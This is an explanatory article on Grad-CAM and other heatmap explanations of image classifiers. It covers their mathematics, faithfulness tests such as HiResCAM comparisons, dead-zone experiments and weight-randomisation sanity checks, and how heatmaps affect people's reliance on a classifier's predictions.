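# Grad-CAM and other heatmap explanations: what they show and how they affect reliance on image classifiers

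## Heatmap explanations of image classifiers and what it means to rely on them

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "boxer", "tiger cat" or "airliner", and gives each class a score. Most modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned weights, and nobody can tell from the weights why a network made a particular prediction. Heatmaps, also known as saliency maps, are a popular attempt to explain predictions. A heatmap is a colour overlay that shows which regions of the picture supposedly mattered for the prediction, usually in warm colours, with cold colours for the rest.

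*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method for drawing such maps. The paper had about 23,500 citations by April 2025, according to *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025). Researchers still use the method routinely. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), for instance, uses it to inspect a network that recognises hand signs. Its popularity doesn't establish that the maps reflect what the model does, that people like them, or that they help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and evidence for any one of these implies little about the other two.

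### From a photograph to a class score

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate Grad-CAM with a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat from the class "tiger cat". Their classifier is VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

A convolutional network processes a photograph in layers, each with its own set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights. In the first layer, the network slides each filter across the photograph, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath at each position, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the photograph matches the filter's pattern, which in this layer may be just an edge at a certain angle. The sums for all positions, with negative ones set to zero, form the filter's feature map. Each later layer applies its filters to the feature maps of the layer before it. Training sets the weights,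 so engineers don't choose what each filter responds to, but filters in late layers tend to respond to larger and more meaningful things, such as parts of objects.

Late feature maps are also coarse. In VGG-16 the last ones measure 14 × 14 cells, as Selvaraju and colleagues note, and each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of the original image. A late layer in the hand-sign network has the same grid, and its heatmaps can show where the hand is but cannot show the fingers separately.

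The remaining layers combine all the feature maps into one raw score per class. The softmax formula then turns these scores into shares, which are positive numbers that add up to one. The share of class c is exp(y_c) divided by the sum of exp(y) over all classes, where y_c is the raw score of class c. For the photograph, VGG-16 gave "boxer" a share of 0.4 and the cat 0.2, with the rest spread over other classes, so it predicted "boxer" with a confidence of 0.4.

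Confidence in this sense is only an output of the formula, and it can be badly wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues computed noise to fool VGG-16 and added it to the same image of a cat and dog. The noise was too faint for a person to notice, but the network labelled the image "airliner" with a confidence of 0.9999.

### What a heatmap shows, and what people want from it

Grad-CAM builds a heatmap for a class the viewer picks. It combines the network's late feature maps, weighting each one by the average gradient of the class score, which is roughly how fast the score would rise if its activations rose. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the same network's heatmap covers the dog for "boxer" and the cat for "tiger cat".

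A Grad-CAM heatmap doesn't show the network's score for a class or why the network chose that class. In the photograph with the added noise, the score for "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still covered the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a tidy map on the right animal is no evidence that the model gave that animal any weight in its prediction. They also acknowledge that the coarse map locates the cat without making clear why the network chose "tiger cat" and not some other cat. Their finer-grained variant, Guided Grad-CAM, brings out details such as the stripes.

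Heatmaps are meant to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguished trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, a distinction that still organises the field. A doctor looking at one X-ray has to decide whether to accept the classifier's prediction, while a hospital choosing between two classifiers has to judge which will work better on its own patients, since accuracy on stored test images may not carry over to them. Their own method, LIME, which also works on text, hides patches of an image, records how the score changes, and highlights the patches that mattered most.

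Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts not used in training. Explanations of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. It is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the class. A hospital's mark on an X-ray can also be a spurious cue if most of the sick patients come from that hospital. A developer who spots such a cue can fix the data and retrain the model, so finding faults is the third proposed use of heatmaps. Selvaraju and colleagues add a more distant use, which is that where a model outperforms people, its explanations might teach them to make better decisions.

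### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Each of these uses seems to require that the map be true to the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines two terms for language models that apply equally well to images. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

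A faithful heatmap can look less sensible than an unfaithful one. Suppose that nearly all the boxer dogs in the training photographs stood on lawns, and that the network learned to score "boxer" by the grass. A faithful heatmap would highlight the grass, which most viewers would find odd but a developer would find very useful. A program that ignored the network and coloured whichever animal filled most of the frame would highlight the dog instead. Its map would look sensible but conceal the fault.

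Real data show a milder version of the second case. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) treated maps of where people looked as explanations of image classifiers and found them less faithful to the classifiers than Grad-CAM maps. Plausibility scores for images often count how many highlighted pixels fall inside a region that a person has drawn, as *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes. A high score means that the map agrees with the person, but the model may have used something else, and its prediction may be wrong. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing regardless of whether the model is correct or the explanation is faithful.

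Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge faithfulness even by careful inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the image or the model. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in the order in which the heatmap ranks them and measure how fast the class score falls. In the hand-sign study, it fell about 2.6 times faster under Grad-CAM's ranking than under a random one. Random order is a weak baseline, because beating it shows that the map carries some information about what the network uses but not how much the map misses.

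Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues note that a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which nobody could understand at a glance. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers will always find some input on which a given method fails, and would rather ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

A heatmap's usefulness is also separate from its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on the model's output. Better decisions by users therefore don't prove that a heatmap is faithful. For a doctor, it matters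 just as much that a perfectly faithful heatmap may show that the model used the right part of the lung without showing that it misclassified what was there.

### Trust, reliance and a worked example

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person follows the model's output or overrides it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, which also depends on time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence. A hurried doctor may accept the output of a system that she distrusts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, criticise research for mostly measuring trust, because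 trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system in the right cases. Out of 729 search results, they kept only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions.

Four outcomes are possible when a person receives a prediction.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepts | Correct judgement | Overreliance |
| The person overrides | Underreliance | Correct judgement |

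Appropriate reliance means accepting right predictions and overriding wrong ones, which are the two cells marked "correct judgement". Schoeffer and colleagues also apply "overreliance" to totals, when a person accepts predictions more often than the model is right. The case-by-case sense is stricter, since a person can accept the right number of predictions and still pick the wrong ones. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if a model is right two times in three and a person accepts its advice two times in three, the person's final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

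In a hypothetical example, a user reviews 100 images with a model that classifies 80 of them correctly. The user's judgement counts as correct if they accept a right prediction or reject a wrong one.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong predictions accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 17 |
| All predictions accepted | 90 | 95 |
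| Wrong predictions overridden | 6 | 3 |
| Correct judgements | 82 | 81 |

With heatmaps, the user accepts 95 predictions instead of 90 and makes 81 correct judgements instead of 82. Researchers who recorded only acceptance would report that heatmaps persuade users to accept more predictions, while those who recorded only accuracy would probably attribute the one-point loss to noise. Neither measure shows that overreliance has risen from 70% to 85% of the wrong predictions, while underreliance has fallen from 5% to 2.5% of the right ones. The gap between the user's acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions has therefore narrowed from 25 percentage points to 12.5.

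The user now overrides less often but chooses what to override equally well. Six of the ten overrides were of wrong predictions before, and three of the five were afterwards. Schoeffer and colleagues propose an index of reliance quality that places a person's accuracy between the worst and the best possible at that person's level of acceptance, and it is 0.6 in both columns. Whether the change is for the worse depends on how serious the errors are. Three more accepted errors may be tolerable when sorting holiday photographs but not when they are missed tumours.

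The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model had been right on 95 of 100 images, the same change in acceptance rates would have raised the number of correct judgements from about 92 to about 93, even though the user was no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reported a similar result with explanations in words instead of heatmaps. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but the explanations' effect on whether users followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

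A user may also accept a prediction without relying on it, for example when they see a boxer in the photograph and then read "boxer" on the screen. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the model's. Some experiments therefore ask for an answer before they reveal the prediction, and then count how often people change their answer. Schoeffer and colleagues see drawbacks in this design, because people may cling to their first answer and because much real work does not include an unaided first judgement.

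### Which comparison isolates the heatmap

To learn what a heatmap adds, experimenters have to compare people who see the prediction and the heatmap with people who see only the prediction, using the same images and model. The two columns of the worked example show this comparison. Jakubik and colleagues included a similar baseline in a study of lending decisions, giving one group the model's recommendation without an explanation.

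Many experiments compare assisted people with people who have no AI at all. This comparison can show whether the prediction and heatmap together help, but not whether the heatmap contributes. Suppose that the invented user would have judged 70 of the 100 images correctly without any model. The prediction and heatmap together bring a gain of 11 correct judgements, which seems to show that the explanation helps. But the prediction alone would have brought a gain of 12, so adding the heatmap lost one correct judgement.

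Comparing the user with the model working alone is misleading in a similar way. Accepting every prediction yields 80 correct judgements, so the user with heatmaps, at 81, still does better than the model, even though the heatmaps reduced the user's correct judgements by one. A stricter experiment would add a group that sees meaningless maps, to separate the effect of a map's content from the effect of seeing any explanation.

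### The kinds of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations into tests without people, experiments with lay people on simplified tasks, and experiments with experts on real tasks. One kind of evaluation cannot substitute for another. When Kares and colleagues compared three heatmap methods, there was no difference between them in the questionnaire results, but users performed best with Grad-CAM, and Guided Backpropagation scored best on the mathematical metrics.

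Mathematical analysis can establish what a heatmap formula guarantees and for which networks. Researchers can also alter a network and check whether the heatmap changes, which exposes an unfaithful method more easily than it certifies a faithful one. Planting a spurious cue is a stronger test, because researchers then know what a faithful map should mark. Comparing heatmaps with regions outlined by experts is a weaker test, since the network may have used something outside those regions. Experiments with lay people can measure overreliance directly and in large samples, but labelling photographs for a small fee is quite different from practising medicine. Clinicians have the relevant skill and face something closer to the real decision in experiments, but they are expensive to recruit. Surveys and records of hospital use show what clinicians want and what hospitals have installed, but not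 whether heatmaps help anyone catch more of the model's errors.

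## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap and what the mathematics guarantees

Grad-CAM starts from a trained convolutional network, a photograph and a class that the viewer picks, such as "tiger cat". The program runs the photograph through the network and keeps the feature maps of one layer. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, because the fully connected layers after it no longer record locations in the picture, and earlier layers gave steadily worse heatmaps.

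### The algorithm step by step

A_k(i, j) is the activation in row i and column j of feature map k, and y_c is the raw score of class c, before the softmax. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of y_c with respect to each activation, ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j). A gradient of 3 means that raising that activation alone by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, produces all these gradients in a single pass from the score back to the chosen layer.

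Next, the program averages the gradients over all Z cells of each feature map (196 cells in VGG-16), which leaves one weight per map:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

It multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the maps together cell by cell, and replaces negative sums with zero:

L_c(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j))

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because cells with negative sums probably belong to other classes. When they kept these values, the maps sometimes also highlighted other objects.

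The result is a grid as coarse as the feature maps. The program enlarges it to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring cells by blending their values. This blending produces the soft, rounded outlines of a Grad-CAM heatmap, which do not show the shape of anything in the picture. The program then subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range, so that the values run from 0 to 1, and converts them to colours.

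Computing the heatmap takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Hiding patches of the photograph one at a time and rerunning the network for each typically takes at least ten times as long, which partly explains Grad-CAM's popularity.

### CAM, the case in which the averaging is exact

Giving each feature map a single average weight may look arbitrary. It comes from an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which works only for networks with a particular ending. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps to a single number, a step known as global average pooling, and one linear layer then turns these averages into class scores. Leaving out a constant, the score is

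y_c = Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j A_k(i, j)

where w_k is the weight that connects feature map k to class c. The order of the sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

y_c = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j [Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)]

The expression in square brackets is the CAM heatmap. Its average over all cells is the class score, so each cell shows exactly how much that position added to or subtracted from the score.

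Grad-CAM gives the same picture as CAM for these networks. Raising any activation in map k by one unit raises the score by w_k/Z, so every gradient in the map equals w_k/Z, and so does their average. The factor 1/Z is the same for every map, so it disappears when the program rescales the colours. CAM is therefore a special case of Grad-CAM.

Grad-CAM's advantage is that it also runs on other networks. To use CAM on VGG-16, which ends in three fully connected layers, engineers had to replace those layers and retrain the network, and its error rate on ImageNet rose from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM requires neither step. But the proof no longer applies when the gradients within a feature map differ from cell to cell.

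### A worked example and the HiResCAM argument

If a network has a single 2 × 2 feature map and the rest of the network is linear, its output is a weighted sum of the four activations. The gradients equal the fixed weights in that sum.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM: feature map × average gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
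| Feature map × gradient, cell by cell | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The average gradient is (3 + 0 + 0 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by 0.5, so it colours the top-left and bottom-right corners equally hot. Multiplying each cell's value by its own gradient shows that the top-left corner adds 6 to the score and the bottom-right corner subtracts 2, for a total of 4. Blanking out the bottom-right corner would raise the score to 6.

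Changing the bottom-right gradient produces other errors. If it were 0, the network would not use that corner, yet the average would be 0.75 and both corners would again be equally hot. If it were −5, the average would be −0.5, no cell would have a positive value, and the heatmap would be blank even though the top-left corner still adds 6 to the score. The example proves that the fault can occur, but not how often, because real layers have hundreds of feature maps whose errors may partly cancel.

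Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the fault to the averaging step and removed it. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

H_c(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) × ∂y_c/∂A_k(i, j)

In the example this gives 6 and −2, and once the negative value is gone only the top-left corner is hot.

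Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. The class score is then a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant, and the gradients are the weights. The cells of the HiResCAM map therefore add up to the score minus the constant, and every cell that raised the score appears hot. With more than one fully connected layer, the gradient describes only how the score responds to small changes in the activations, and the cells may not add up to the score minus a constant.

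| How the network ends | Example | Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer | HiResCAM at the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one linear layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Exact, same map as CAM | Exact, same map as CAM |
| One fully connected layer, no pooling | ResNet and DenseNet with the pooling removed | No guarantee | Exact |
| Several fully connected layers | VGG-16 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

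The title of the paper therefore overstates the case for switching. The two methods produce the same heatmap on a standard ResNet, so Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step to compare them. Neither method has a proven guarantee on VGG-16, the network used for most of the original Grad-CAM illustrations. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that combined such a guarantee with consistently class-specific maps for every convolutional network.

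When Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps differ, people tend to find the Grad-CAM map more sensible. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the altered ResNet-34. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 53% of answers rated Grad-CAM as more focused on the dog, and 26% chose HiResCAM. This network ends in one fully connected layer, so HiResCAM was exact and Grad-CAM's extra coverage of the dog came from the averaging, which made its map more plausible but less faithful.

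### Heat in places the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the averaging fault on a network that could not use the bottom of the picture. They trained a variant of VGG-16 in which the weights from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps stayed at zero. They calculated that the bottom 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows, 24% of the image, could not affect any score. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without this restriction, so it was a realistic classifier.

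Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made 200 pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same class in the dead zone. Half were spliced photographs and half came from an image generator. A faithful heatmap would show no heat in the dead zone. To measure the heat there, they took the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in that part of the map and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. Grad-CAM averaged 0.23 on the spliced pictures and 0.22 on the generated ones. HiResCAM scored exactly 0 on both, because the gradients of the blocked cells are zero.

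They also proved a theorem for a much simpler network, with one convolutional layer, one linear layer and random weights. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the picture is not black, including in areas the network has no access to. The theorem covers only untrained networks, but the experiment suggests that training doesn't remove the problem.

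HiResCAM made a different error in this test. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, although only 24% of the picture could not influence the score. A cell in a late layer depends on a much larger area of the photograph than the 16 × 16 pixels the program colors for it, so pixels in the middle of the picture could still influence the score through cells higher up. The guarantee for HiResCAM, like the one for CAM, therefore applies to cells of the feature maps. Every method in this family approximates the step from cells to pixels.

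Averaging the gradients into one weight per feature map also keeps more of the image's layout. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, notes that individual gradients in a deep network can be noisy or close to zero, whereas the feature maps reliably preserve that layout. Averaging may well make Grad-CAM heatmaps steadier, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Related methods

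Experiments on heatmaps also repeatedly use Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a map from Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation traces gradients back to the pixels and discards negative ones along the way. Draelos and Carin note that Guided Grad-CAM fails randomization tests that plain Grad-CAM passes.

Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average of the gradients with a weighted average that emphasises positive contributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it as a way to handle pictures with several objects of the same class. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It enlarges each feature map, lays it over the photograph as a mask, runs the network on the masked photograph and bases the weight on the resulting class score. It is typically hundreds of times slower because it needs a run for every feature map. Both methods still give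 each feature map a single weight, and both put heat in the dead zone of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, averaging about 0.29 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.19 for Score-CAM.

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients assign importance to parts of the input, whereas Grad-CAM assigns it to cells in a late layer. LIME hides patches of the image, records the classifier's scores, and fits a linear model whose coefficients are the importance values.

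SHAP uses the Shapley value, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players that comes from game theory. For an image classifier, the players are pixels or patches and the winnings are the class score. A patch's Shapley value is the change in the score when the patch is added to the image, averaged over all possible orders of adding the patches. Calculating this exactly for n patches takes on the order of 2ⁿ runs of the network, so in practice SHAP approximates it.

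Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline b, often a black image, and blends it gradually into the photograph x. The attribution of pixel j is its change in brightness multiplied by its average gradient along the way:

φ_j = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + t(x − b)) dt

### What the heatmap leaves out

Even an exact Grad-CAM map doesn't show which features the network detected at each spot, because the method adds the weighted feature maps together. If one filter responds to stripes and another to pointed ears, a cell where stripes contribute 3 and ears contribute 1 looks the same as a cell with the contributions reversed. The weights α_k still contain some of this information, and Selvaraju and colleagues used them to produce explanations in words. They took a network that recognises places, labelled its filters with concepts using another method, and listed the filters with the highest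 and lowest weights. For "bookstore", the filters with the highest weights included ones for books and shelves, and those with the lowest included ones for sky, road, water and cars.

Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class from the heatmap. To show this evidence, Selvaraju and colleagues offer a second map that reverses the sign of the gradients and highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. But this map has the same averaging fault. In the worked example, the reversed weight is −0.5 and all the values are negative or zero, so the second map is blank and neither map shows that the bottom-right corner lowers the score.

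Rescaling every map to run from 0 to 1 removes information about how strong the evidence is. A map whose highest value is 50 can look identical to one whose highest value is 0.05. The original values can be informative. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a proposed class if the highest value in its Grad-CAM map fell below a threshold.

### The cat that the network called an airliner

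The map also omits any comparison between classes. In the photograph with the added noise, the share of "tiger cat" had fallen to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, against 0.9999 for "airliner", yet the map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues read this as robustness, but the formula suggests that it happened because the map doesn't depend on the scores of other classes.

Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the raw score for "tiger cat", before the softmax compares that score with the others, so the score for "airliner" does not enter the calculation. The two shares imply that the raw "airliner" score was about 37 points higher than the "tiger cat" score, because the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares. If the "airliner" score had been 370 points higher instead and everything else had stayed the same, the map for "tiger cat" would not have changed.

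The noise also reversed which animal scored higher. By the same arithmetic, the raw score for "boxer" was about 0.7 points above that for "tiger cat" in the original photograph and almost 9 points below it in the noisy one. Both maps still covered the right animal, so a viewer would not have noticed the reversal from the maps.

A Grad-CAM map for a class therefore shows where the network detects features that tend to raise that class's score, even if the network assigns the class a very low probability. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia and asks for the "pneumonia" map of an X-ray that the model labelled healthy may see a convincing highlighted patch of lung and could mistake it for confirmation. The map's stability also makes it less useful for exposing manipulated images.

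One possible remedy is to take the gradient of the share instead of the raw score. If p_c is the share of class c, then

∂p_c/∂A = p_c × (∂y_c/∂A − Σ_d p_d ∂y_d/∂A)

where the sum runs over all classes d. When "airliner" holds nearly the whole share, the expression in brackets is close to the gradient of the "tiger cat" score minus the gradient of the "airliner" score. The map would then show what favours the cat over the airliner. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for this choice, on the ground that these gradients best capture how an input affects the output for a class. A practical difficulty is that the factor p_c makes all the gradients minute when the share is 10⁻¹⁷. Cai sees limitations in both raw scores and shares, and proposes a third quantity to replace them.

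### The impossibility theorem

Unlike Grad-CAM, which lacks a general guarantee, methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients rest on explicit axioms. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved that satisfying two of the best-known axioms does not make a method reliable on a basic question.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

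A developer might want to know whether a small change to one feature would change a classifier's output, for example whether the output depends on the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. The developer sees only the attribution and answers yes or no. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the output does depend on the feature, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it does not, each calculated for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that with any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its attributions, specificity is at most one minus sensitivity, a limit that tossing a coin already reaches with 0.5 for each.

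A made-up example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Completeness then requires the attribution to equal the model's output at 1 minus its output at 0. Each of the three models in the table follows straight lines between the listed values and continues with the same slope beyond 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope around the input |
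|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls, then rises | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rises, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flat model and the model that falls and then rises have the same attribution, but only one responds to small changes in the input. The model that rises and then stays flat has a large attribution but does not respond to such changes. Because completeness ties the attribution to the distant baseline, the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input can hide its behaviour near the input. The general proof constructs such models for any local behaviour and any attribution value. It requires that the baseline extend beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the input and that the family of models include these bent lines, as neural networks do.

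The plain gradient is sufficient to answer the question if the changes are small enough, so on this task a cruder method works better than the more principled ones. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model on many altered inputs.

The theorem concerns worst cases, and trained networks might not be among them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested neural networks trained on real data, and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On images, plain gradients and LIME did no better. But the image experiments used single pixels as features, while people read heatmaps by region, so the experiments are weaker evidence about heatmaps than the theorem is about attributions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody should expect a simple sum to capture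 a highly non-linear model. This objection seems a little unfair, since the conflict appears even in models as simple as the three in the table.

The theorem doesn't directly cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM satisfies neither axiom, as *GRALIS* (2026) notes. It is not complete, since its values in the worked example add up to 2 while the score is 4. It is not linear, because it sets negative sums to zero, so the map for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of their maps. The theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail, but being outside its scope doesn't make Grad-CAM reliable, because Grad-CAM can fail in other ways.

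The theorem also does not contradict the guarantees for CAM and HiResCAM, which apply only where the part of the network after the last convolutional layer is linear. A linear model responds to a given change in its input the same way everywhere, so its response at one input also holds at others. The guarantees do not cover the many non-linear layers between the pixels and the last feature maps, so a CAM map shows exactly which cells raised the score, but not what in the photograph made those cells active.

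### Vision transformers

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and converts each into a list of numbers called a token. The standard design adds one classification token, from which the network computes the class scores at the end. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others.

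*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers adapt Grad-CAM to this design. One approach takes the tokens at some point in the network, drops the classification token and arranges the rest in a grid that matches the positions of their patches in the image. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, gives a 14 × 14 grid. Each token is a list of numbers, and the numbers at the same position in every list form one feature map. The rest of the algorithm runs as before. Another approach uses the attention weights, which record how strongly the classification token draws on each patch.

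The token grid corresponds less closely to the picture than the grid in a convolutional network does. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that convolution builds locality into a network, while attention relates distant parts of the image. By the late layers, the token in the top-left cell may contain information from anywhere in the photograph, so heat in that cell doesn't show that the top-left patch mattered.

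The usual choice of the last layer also fails. Only the classification token goes on to the final classifier, so changing the other tokens after the last layer has no effect on the score. Their gradients are zero, and the map can be nearly blank. Researchers therefore have to use an earlier layer, and they have not agreed on which one. Wall and colleagues drew maps from every layer of a standard vision transformer for a single photograph of a terrier, using several kinds of internal values and two ways of averaging the gradients. Some maps covered the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Wall and colleagues count well over 100 defensible versions of Grad-CAM for this one network.

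Publications rarely specify which version they used. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, found in an April 2026 search of a few major venues. For the method, 101 of them cited only the original paper or other techniques designed for convolutional networks, and 13 cited nothing. Only 26 justified their adaptation or explicitly relied on earlier work that introduced one, and those 26 used 13 different adaptations. With so many maps to choose from, authors can pick the one that looks most convincing, even without meaning to, and readers have no way to check whether they did.

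## Tests of whether heatmaps change when the model changes

A heatmap that explains a network should change if researchers destroy what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Plain Grad-CAM passed both, but Guided Grad-CAM failed.

### Scrambling the weights and shuffling the labels

The first test starts with a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The researchers replace the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers and draw the heatmap again. They then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left, comparing each new map with the original. In a variant, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the others intact to see which layers the map depends on.

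Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on six networks. Two were large convolutional networks: Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and Inception v4, trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. They scrambled Inception v3 in 17 steps. The other four were small: a convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained once on handwritten digits (MNIST) and once on small images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

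The second test changes the training data. The researchers shuffle the labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and train a new network until it predicts the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorising the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compare its heatmaps with those of a properly trained network on the same test images. If shuffling the diagnoses in a training set of CT scans did not change the heatmaps, the heatmaps could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

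Adebayo and colleagues used several measures of similarity, because no single number shows whether two maps look alike. Spearman's rank correlation ranks the pixels of each map by value and measures how well the two rankings agree, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. They calculated it with both signed and absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the average, variation and pattern of values in small patches of the two maps. The last measure compares the directions of edges in the maps.

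Plain gradient maps, which show how strongly the class score responds to each pixel, changed a great deal when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Grad-CAM maps also changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same whichever layers were randomized. For the network that estimates ages, the Guided Backpropagation map of an X-ray was virtually indistinguishable from the one produced by the same network with completely random weights.

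Training on shuffled labels gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence, so a viewer would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing useful.

Integrated Gradients fell in between. After several rounds of scrambling, the outline of a bird was still visible in its map and the unsigned correlation remained high, but the signed correlation dropped to zero almost at once. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the image remain visible even when the gradients are meaningless. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also attributed the similarity between maps before and after scrambling to this multiplication.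 They found that the conclusions for images do not apply directly to text.

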